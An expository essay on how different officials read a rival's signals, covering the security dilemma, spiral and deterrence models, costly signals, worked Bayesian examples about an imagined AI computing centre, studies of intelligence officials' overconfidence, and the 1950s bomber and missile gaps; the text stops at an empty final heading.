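# How governments, militaries and AI laboratories read the same signals differently, and the risk of miscalculation

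## Why one signal gets several readings

States seldom know for certain what a rival can do, and they know even less about what it intends to do. They infer both from what they can observe, such as a new bomber on a runway, a military exercise near a border, a speech or an order for computer chips. The United States and the Soviet Union did this through four decades of Cold War, when a wrong inference could have led to a nuclear exchange. The United States and China now do it with artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies hold much of the evidence, and the same data centre can support a chatbot or a weapons programme.

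A *signal* is anything a rival does, builds or says that others use to infer its abilities or aims, whether or not the rival meant to send a message. *Capability* is what a rival can do, and *intention* is what it aims to do. A *miscalculation* is a decision that is based on a wrong belief about a rival and leaves the decision-maker worse off.

A war can begin without a misperception. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) points out that a government can rationally go to war expecting to lose if the concessions that would keep the peace look worse. He argues that Japan's leaders did misjudge the United States in 1941, but that they did not need to expect victory to strike, because they equated giving up China with giving up national survival. Misperception can even keep the peace, Van Evera notes in *What Were They Thinking?*, because a state that is insecure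 without knowing it may refrain from a war it would otherwise start. More often misperception leads to war, and Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, traces several routes, some starting from too much alarm and others from too little: military overconfidence, failed threats, failed concessions, arms races, a first strike made in fear, and a failure to arm or deter in time.

### Five kinds of reader

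Within one country, people in at least five kinds of job read the same signal. Each group uses its own evidence, and critics accuse each of a different mistake.

| Reader | Evidence closest to hand | Mistake that brings blame |
|---|---|---|
| Military planner | Numbers and ranges of weapons, bases, exercises | Too small a force on the day of an attack |
| Intelligence analyst | Satellite pictures, intercepted messages, agents' reports | A missed warning or, after a false one, crying wolf |
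| Scientist or engineer | Published papers, test results, physical limits | A wrong judgement of what a rival can build, and how soon |
| Company leader | Competitors' products, hiring and orders for parts | Falling behind a competitor |
| Head of government | Summaries from all the others, talks with foreign leaders | A needless war, or a surrender to threats |

The table is a sketch of pressures, and researchers have tested how far real analysts and leaders conform to it.

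Planners practise *worst-case planning*, which means preparing for the most dangerous plausible rival instead of the most likely one. Robert McNamara defended the practice in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US defence secretary in 1967. He argued that planners had to be conservative about both the capabilities and the intentions of a potential aggressor, since "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The US Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* similarly required American forces to be able to destroy the Soviet Union and China even if war began in the worst conditions anyone could reasonably assume. McNamara also knew how wrong an alarming estimate could be. He told WGBH in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had found in his first weeks in office that the feared "missile gap" was in America's favour.

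An older planning document shows how the habit can affect which options planners consider, as well as how they judge them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reprints part of a 1903 memorandum in which a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, weighed a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a "defensive advantage", and if Russia alone did, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never listed the case in which neither side built, and he treated the same kind of railway as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian.

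Analysts sometimes have to estimate how an adversary will read their own side's moves. In 1953, American intelligence agencies tried to judge how Moscow and Beijing would respond to military pressure for an armistice in Korea. They thought the communist governments would probably settle if they faced a clear choice before military operations began. But they also thought that such a choice would be extremely hard to present, and that settling would be harder once operations had begun because prestige would be at stake.

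Scientists know best what a machine can do, but that knowledge does not settle how dangerous it would be to come second. In 1949, American physicists split over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed and Edward Teller supported. As Jervis describes the dispute, opponents believed the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed such a lead made catastrophe all but certain.

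Company leaders matter more with AI than they did with bombers, because their firms develop the technology largely for their own purposes. They also have a financial stake in how signals are read. Jervis observed of the arms industry that when influential groups value weapons for their own sake, even states satisfied with the status quo find it hard to cooperate.

Heads of government can suffer for either mistake, though perhaps not equally. According to Jervis, voters and opponents turn more readily on a government that seems to give up something the country already has than on one that fails to gain something new.

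However, people's jobs do not determine how they read a signal. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. The military departments, which should have been the alarmed party by the table's logic, generally disagreed with him. Vansittart was right, but Jervis adds that it is not clear he reasoned better or had more evidence than the people who were wrong.

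All five readers are susceptible to *mirror imaging*, the assumption that a rival thinks and acts as they do. In the autumn of 1950, American troops in Korea were advancing toward the Yalu River, the border with China. The US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he assumed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure it had had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility instead of correcting their original mistake.

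### The security dilemma

Defensive preparations often do not look defensive. Herz (1950) explained why in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each worries about attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, so they "prepare for the worst", and the cycle repeats even if nobody wants a war.

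Herz used the term *security dilemma* for the predicament in which steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a country, where a householder who puts bars on the windows worries only burglars. By contrast, the fleet Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany had built its navy against Britain, but the British tended to forget that the Royal Navy could threaten German trade and colonies in every quarrel.

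The dilemma is worse for some states than for others. In Jervis's terms, a state that can survive being cheated has time to learn whether it is being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for a troublemaker on the Continent to show its aims before acting. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs.

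### Two models and two opposite remedies

Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, describes two models of conflict, and how a state should respond to a threatening rival depends on which one applies. In the *spiral model*, fearful states provoke each other. One side makes a threat, expecting better behaviour, but the other arms itself out of fear or anger. The first side then decides that its threat was too mild and makes a bigger one. In the *deterrence model*, weakness encourages an aggressive state. When another state makes a concession, expecting to satisfy it, the aggressor concludes that threats work and demands more. When the conceding state finally sets a limit, the aggressor does not believe it.

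Conciliation is the way to end a spiral, but it emboldens an aggressor that firmness might have stopped. Firmness, however, makes a fearful state more afraid. Jervis therefore regards the long quarrel between supporters of the spiral and deterrence models as mostly about the rival's intentions, since people who agree on what the rival wants tend to agree on what to do.

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, offers some tests for when concessions are dangerous. They are most dangerous when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, because it will assume everyone else knows too and see any concession as weakness. They are also riskier when the rival is strong, and when the thing conceded makes the next demand easier to enforce. An aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party may be safer to appease. These tests are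 sensible, but to apply them a government must already know much of what it is trying to find out.

Observers also can't tell from the course of a quarrel which model fits. American and Japanese threats mounted through the 1930s in what looks from a distance like a spiral. Jervis argues that the exchange mainly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start, because Japan would risk defeat to dominate China and the United States would fight to prevent it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and separate them from conflicts that stem from competition for security itself.

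Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Threatening acts are dramatic, while cooperative ones can seem like non-events. American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet signature of the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, and the Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War attracted little notice. His evidence is a collection of cases rather than a count, so the frequency is a judgement. He names two exceptions, in which a state did believe its rival was afraid: the British view of Germany in the 1930s and the Israeli view of Egypt before the 1973 war. In both cases, the supposedly frightened rival went on to attack. Lessons from the previous war had helped to produce both readings, which suggests that a government can correct for the more common error and then make the opposite one.

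### Why rivals cannot simply ask

British officials often discussed asking Hitler directly what he wanted, and the United States asked Stalin the same question soon after the Second World War. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why such answers are so unreliable.

He begins from a puzzle. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would bring. Suppose that two states dispute $100 and that a war would cost each of them $20. If both expect even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 less $20), and any split that gives each side more than $30 beats it. If both feel certain of winning, each values the war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Comparing notes ought to remove the disagreement, so something must prevent it. Fearon's answer is that leaders have private information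 about their strength and their willingness to fight, together with reasons to misstate it. (His other main explanation, that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain, concerns broken promises more than misread signals.)

A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better bargain, or hide it to protect its war plans. It may also hide its readiness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. It might have won concessions by showing the Russians how well prepared it was, but they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how it meant to win would have made winning less likely.

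A state can therefore learn very little from a rival's words alone. If tough statements led a state to seize less, every rival would make them, whatever its real resolve, and the state could not tell which rivals meant them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

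A *costly signal* works better. It is an act that reveals a state's aims because a state with other aims would lose too much by taking it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. He focuses mainly on how a state proves that it will fight, and he warns that such proofs can raise the risk of war, since the acts that convince are often hard to reverse. By the same logic, a state can show that its aims are peaceful by doing something that would be too damaging for an aggressor to do.

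Fearon also denies that the security dilemma explains war by itself. One state's weapons may frighten another, but that fear does not explain why the two could not strike a bargain. If the arming state failed to foresee the reaction, it miscalculated, and we still need to explain why signals did not correct the mistake. The objection seems fair, and a small calculation shows one way signals can fail to correct such a mistake.

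### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Country A builds a huge computing centre, which could serve commerce or the armed forces. Readers in Country B agree that A would build such a centre with probability 0.8 if it sought military dominance and 0.4 if it did not. The signal is thus twice as likely from a dangerous A as from a harmless one. A reader who beforehand gave the dangerous A a probability *p* should now give it

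0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)).

Three readers who started at 10%, 25% and 50% arrive at about 18%, 40% and 67%. They still disagree, even though they saw the same event, gave it the same weight as evidence and reasoned correctly. They may also disagree about the 0.4. An engineer who thinks any prosperous country would build the centre, so that both probabilities are 0.8, should not change their estimate.

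People who judge a threat equally likely can still act differently. A *hedge* is a precaution against a threat that may not exist. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *F* the loss from a false alarm (hedging against a harmless rival), and *M* the loss from a missed threat. Hedging makes sense when the expected loss from a miss, *pM*, is larger than the expected loss from a false alarm, (1 − *p*)*F*, which happens when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). A planner for whom *M* is nine times *F* hedges when *p* is above 10%, while a leader for whom the two losses are equal hedges only when it is above 50%.

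| Belief before | Belief after | Planner (acts above 10%) | Leader (acts above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Hedges | Waits |
| 25% | 40% | Hedges | Waits |
| 50% | 67% | Hedges | Hedges |

Jervis made the same distinction in words. People differ in how much threat they see and in how much they will give up for security. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and just after 1918 it was also willing to give up more for security. In his account, the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb was largely about *M*.

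At 18%, the planner's hedge will prove needless 82 times in 100. It is still the right choice because the expected loss from hedging is 0.82*F*, while the expected loss from waiting is 0.18 × 9*F*, or 1.62*F*. A single false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the planner reasoned badly, and the same is true of a single missed threat and the leader.

The threshold depends on what the planner includes in *F*. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson and later an assistant secretary of defense, once argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful the only loss would be wasted money. He was describing Jackson's views, though Jervis thinks they fitted Perle's own. The argument leaves out the rival's reaction. If that reaction makes a false alarm three times as bad as the planner supposed,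 the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the planner at 18% ought to wait.

Suppose A's leaders think there is a 30% chance that B is aggressive, and then B hedges. Aggressive states would hedge 90% of the time, and defensive states, which are nervous too, would hedge 60% of the time. The leaders' estimate of the chance that B is aggressive should therefore rise to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. But if they wrongly think defensive states would hedge only 20% of the time, their estimate rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If they hedge whenever their estimate exceeds 50%, they will hedge in the second case but not the first, even though B has acted the same way in both. Their only error is to underestimate how often frightened, peaceful states hedge, but it makes a reasonable precaution look like preparation for attack.

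Leaders have made this error in public. In 1949 Acheson told the Senate that the North Atlantic Treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which troubles only burglars. As Jervis reconstructs the reasoning, a state that believes its peaceful aims are obvious must conclude that anyone who arms against it has hostile aims. In the example, this error corresponds to writing 20% where 60% belongs.

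B can then make the same error about A. After the computing centre, B's leader put the chance that A is dangerous at 40% and was waiting, but now sees A hedge in reply. If the leader correctly judges that a peaceful A would hedge 60% of the time and a dangerous one 90%, the estimate rises to 50%, which is not quite enough to act on. If the leader makes A's mistake, it rises to 75%. After two rounds, each government is convinced that the other is hostile, though both may be peaceful.

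A costly signal could interrupt this. Suppose A opens the centre to foreign inspectors before anyone hedges. A harmless A would do this 40% of the time, but a dangerous A, which has something to hide, would do it only 4% of the time. A reader in B who had put the chance that A is dangerous at 40% would then lower it to about 6%, below even the planner's threshold.

Changing one number produces the opposite mistake. If A's leaders believe that defensive states hedge just as often as aggressive ones, they learn nothing from B's preparations, and their estimate stays at 30% however much B arms. British leaders in the 1930s were close to that position. Partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, they were ready to see German demands as limited grievances that a fair settlement could resolve. Jervis judged their policy well designed for a Germany that wanted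 to keep the peace.

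## Do analysts and leaders really look at different evidence?

Officials can disagree about a rival without noticing. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that an invasion of Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds it meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. A leader who acts on a threat only when it is more likely than not would have prepared for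 war at the highest odds but not at the lowest.

The estimate was the board's twenty-ninth, and Kent wondered whether its members had spent five months agreeing only on wording. He and a colleague drew up a chart in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted that the second point was true and said he deplored it.

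His story is one man's recollection of one document, written down in 1964, but there are similar cases. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan for the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Official vocabularies have not solved the problem. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood the terms used by the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence less well than vocabularies based on evidence of how people interpret the words.

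Percentages would remove the ambiguity, but many officials worry that a number makes a judgement look more scientific than it is and may lead decision-makers to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read invented proposals, including a raid to free three aid workers held by Islamic State in Syria. In one version, some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the target and that, if so, troops were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. All of them then rated their support for the raid on a seven-point scale.

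If the numbers had any effect, they made officials more cautious. Among 199 students at Air University, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The 208 participants at the National War College judged three kinds of operation, each with hopeful, middling or discouraging odds. Their support fell by only 0.10 overall, which could easily be chance. Support dropped clearly in only one of the nine combinations, but that was the same version of the hostage raid that the Air University students had read.

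The experiment did not show why numbers had this effect, or whether the extra caution was wise. One possible reason for the effect is that readers can multiply numbers. A 65% chance of finding the hostages and an 80% chance of then rescuing them give a 52% chance of success, which is hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely".

Giving probabilities as numbers also reveals disagreements that words would hide. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In facing national security dilemmas, CIA puts probabilities into words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation".

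### Meetings and missile counts

To find out why officials disagree about an adversary's aims, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo went to the archives. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an article from 2013, she compares three theories of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions:

- **Capabilities:** observers watch the adversary's armed forces and infer hostility when they grow.
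- **Behaviour:** observers watch costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty.
- **Selective attention:** observers in different jobs watch different things. This is Yarhi-Milo's own theory. Leaders look for whatever their own ideas about the adversary tell them is revealing, and they give great weight to vivid experiences such as face-to-face meetings, even when these cost the adversary nothing. Intelligence services look at weapons, because they put most of their effort into counting them.

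She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials about three episodes: American views of the Soviet Union in 1977–80 and in 1985–88, and British views of Germany in 1934–39. For each, she checked when judgements changed and what reasons people gave for them.

In the first episode, the Soviet arsenal was growing, and Soviet forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978 and invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979. In February 1978, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but left out Soviet military capabilities. Brzezinski came to believe that the Soviets had a grand design for expansion. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought they were taking opportunities as they arose, even after the invasion of Afghanistan. Carter stayed closer to Vance's view until the invasion,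 which he took partly as a personal betrayal. Six months earlier he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna and believed they had reached an understanding.

The intelligence agencies also disagreed with each other. The military agencies considered the Soviet Union expansionist, while the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau considered it opportunistic. But they all based their arguments on the balance of forces. Agencies that thought the Soviets were more confident in their power expected more aggression, and the joint estimates rarely mentioned the behaviour that Carter and his advisers were arguing about.

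Leaders and analysts diverged most clearly at the end of the Cold War. In 1987 and 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By mid-1988, President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had fundamentally changed their view of Soviet aims, but the intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates of those aims until mid-1989. Reagan gave weight to Gorbachev's actions and to the impression Gorbachev had made on him at four summits. He was also struck that some people on lists he had given Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union.

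In the British case, Neville Chamberlain wrote in September 1938 that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his cabinet colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. The Chiefs of Staff were tracking German rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland more than two years before that date.

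With hindsight, neither kind of evidence looks more reliable in general, though Yarhi-Milo herself does not judge who read the adversary correctly. Personal impressions helped Reagan recognise a real change but led Chamberlain to trust Hitler, who was lying to him. Counting weapons made the British chiefs too relaxed about when war might come and the American agencies slow to notice that Soviet policy had changed.

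The American analysts also reasoned in a circle, and did not always recognise it. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. In the 1980s they overstated Soviet hostility partly because they had overestimated Soviet strategic forces.

Leaders and analysts differed partly because they had access to different evidence. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said that when he briefed the president he had to remember that Carter might have met Brezhnev the week before. Turner had never met Brezhnev, so he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader better. Leaders understandably draw on such meetings, but they may also neglect what their analysts can add. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* on her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo believes that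 leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. In the two Cold War episodes, she found no sign that leaders used the joint intelligence estimates to judge Soviet aims.

The British part of the evidence is weaker. The Foreign Office, rather than the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence, so the chiefs naturally wrote mostly about weapons. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that this rules out firm conclusions about how the chiefs judged Hitler's long-term aims. More generally, archives contain the reasons officials chose to record, which may not be the reasons they acted on.

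### When a costly signal fails to reassure

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary for most of his presidency, never accepted that Soviet aims had changed. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. Gorbachev had done what the theory of costly signals recommends, but it did not change Weinberger's mind.

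Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that the usual models of signalling treat the cost of an act as a property of the act and leave out the person who receives the signal. But people tend to accept information that fits their general beliefs and dismiss information that does not, so two observers may disagree about whether an act was costly at all.

In the example of the imaginary computing centre, suppose the reader in Country B who put the chance that Country A is dangerous at 67% now sees A let in foreign inspectors. With the same probabilities as before (40% for a harmless A, 4% for a dangerous one), the estimate should fall to 17%. If the reader thinks a dangerous A would stage such a visit 30% of the time, it should fall only to 60%. Both calculations are correct. But if readers expect a staged visit only because they already distrust A, inspections will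 do least to reassure those who distrust A most.

Such distrust can be justified. Chamberlain's sceptical colleagues were right to discount Hitler's assurances, and a government that never discounted a friendly gesture would be easy to deceive. The distrust of individual officials also does not determine how a government will respond, since Reagan and Shultz changed American policy without persuading Weinberger.

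### How sure officials are

Differences in evidence would do less harm if officials knew how uncertain their conclusions were. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials, about three-quarters of them serving officers, were attending advanced military education programmes in Canada, Norway and the United States and at the NATO Defense College. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true, only about 57% were true. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

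Friedman also gave each participant a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and the truth, counted as 1 if a statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.250. Sixty-eight per cent of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Military and civilian officials did not differ significantly, so these results do not show the contrast between cautious planners and other officials.

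The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. In one experiment, half estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average total was 110%, and 244 had totals above 100%. Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to exaggerated threats, but it could also produce false comfort. Officials may overestimate the chance of an attack if asked whether a rival's exercise is cover for one, and underestimate it if asked whether the exercise is only an exercise.

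Some of this overconfidence seems fairly easy to reduce. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). Even the officials who did the reading scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

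Switching between words and numbers does not cure overconfidence either. Statements that officials in Friedman's study called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. In a second experiment in the 2017 study by Friedman and colleagues, National War College participants who gave their own estimates as percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because they chose more extreme values. There was no significant difference between the two formats among the better half of participants. Numbers may therefore help readers but lead less careful analysts to overstate their estimates.

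### Would the same errors appear in a crisis?

These surveys measure quick, individual judgements, and finished intelligence does not always have the same faults. Friedman reviews several studies of real forecasts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman thinks internal review may restrain analysts' natural overconfidence, sometimes too much.

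Friedman argues that the stress and lack of time in a crisis make officials rely on their intuitions. If so, his results may describe hurried decisions better than finished estimates. His argument is plausible, but his surveys did not test it. Officials in a crisis also have far more at stake than students answering a questionnaire, and they usually decide in groups, which can correct individual errors or make them worse. Yarhi-Milo's archival research covers how officials judged an adversary's aims over years, which is a different task from judging whether it will attack this week.

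Both bodies of evidence also come mostly from Western countries and their partners. Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies because she could not get adequate records from other kinds of state. Friedman's participants came from NATO countries and their partners, and he says it is impossible to know whether his findings apply to officials in countries such as China. His participants were also all government officials, so their answers don't directly show how scientists or company leaders judge a rival.

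## The bomber and missile gaps, 1955 to 1961

Between 1955 and 1961, many American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in intercontinental nuclear bombers (the "bomber gap") and soon afterwards in intercontinental nuclear missiles (the "missile gap"). The United States was ahead in both. Soviet security kept foreigners out of most of the country, so the forecasters had little evidence and made assumptions about the rest.

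### Counting bombers

In July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 new Soviet heavy bombers called Bisons. Air Force analysts reasoned that about twice as many must exist. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to a deception in which the same ten aircraft, probably the only ones yet built, apparently flew past more than once. But Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that nobody has confirmed this theory.

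The display seemed to confirm a calculation based on the Moscow factory that built the Bison. Air Force analysts estimated the factory's floor space from German aerial photographs taken in the Second World War. They assumed that it ran two shifts, made bombers in batches of ten and would speed up as American aircraft plants had, and that a second factory would open later. This gave about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. The analysts thought the Soviet Union would need roughly that many to hit its American targets, so their estimates of Soviet production and Soviet needs appeared to support each other.

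In March 1956 the agencies jointly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. According to the CIA history, it built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

Economists at the CIA found the mistake by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made, and the time between numbers 22 and 24 was about the same as the time between 24 and 31. The factory therefore had no time to build aircraft with the missing numbers. It was making bombers in batches of five, at about half the assumed rate, so Soviet leaders were in less of a hurry than the Air Force believed.

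The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh its other evidence, but the forecasts soon fell. According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son and aide, the agencies expected in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. In 1958 they expected 100 to 200.

### The same number, a different weapon

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, the American agencies forecast 500 operational Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow ran a crash programme. Kaplan argues that the number came from their earlier bomber forecast. They had dropped the forecast of 500 bombers, he argues, but still believed the Soviet Union wanted a force of that size.

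The agencies' forecasts later diverged. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gives its own summary of the disagreement in August 1960, and a staff note, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), adds the figures for mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret history for the CIA, gives the forecasts of June 1961 and the later count. The last row comes from the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). All the numbers are for ICBM launchers. The CIA column for 1961 shows the agencies' joint estimate, which the Army and Navy accepted in September.

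| Forecast made | Forecast for | Air Force | CIA | Army and Navy | Later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1962 | 300 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 250 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 91 |

### How the forecasters worked

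In a February 1960 estimate, the agencies still used factory capacity, tying the low end of their range to the output of one missile plant and the high end to the output of two. Army intelligence objected, saying it saw no sign that the Soviet Union had made more ICBMs than it needed for tests.

Analysts also worked backwards from Soviet goals to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would want. The Air Force believed that it wanted outright military superiority, while most other agencies thought it wanted a force for deterrence and for striking first if war seemed imminent. Analysts calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. But the CIA acknowledged in 1960 that small changes in the assumptions altered the answer too much for it to be a reliable guide. The method was also circular, because every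 new American base raised the number of missiles that Americans expected the Soviet Union to want. In *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a briefer told the president that Soviet planners would have about 40 targets to hit at first and about 140 as the United States added bases.

Missile tests were better evidence, but they could still be interpreted in different ways. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas ICBM, whose engineers had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that the Soviet Union must have carried out far more than six. Lanphier was right that six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, but he assumed that the error was in the count of tests, not the forecast. An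 interagency committee found no evidence to support him and suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

A panel of engineers and military officers led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft drew the opposite conclusion in August 1959. They had expected 20 to 30 more tests since the previous November, but there had been only 15, so they judged the Soviet pace to be "deliberate". They still thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, because they did not doubt that it would deploy the missile it was testing. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958, unseen by the panel, to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller model.

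The hardest question was how to interpret the lack of evidence of deployed missiles. By April 1960 an interagency group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts, drawing on the experience of American missile contractors, estimated that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be difficult to hide. The Army argued that dismissing this negative evidence produced "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force argued that the searchers were missing the sites, and some SAC intelligence officers claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

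Finding few missile sites is stronger evidence that few exist when the search has covered more ground. Suppose the Soviet Union had 200 launchers in 25 complexes of eight. If photographs covered a random 5% of the likely areas, the chance of seeing no complexes would be 28%. If they covered half, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about one in 500. The U-2 spy plane had left large areas unphotographed. By September 1961, the CIA believed it had good coverage of more than half the likely deployment areas, and it had found five confirmed or possible complexes.

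### How much did budgets explain?

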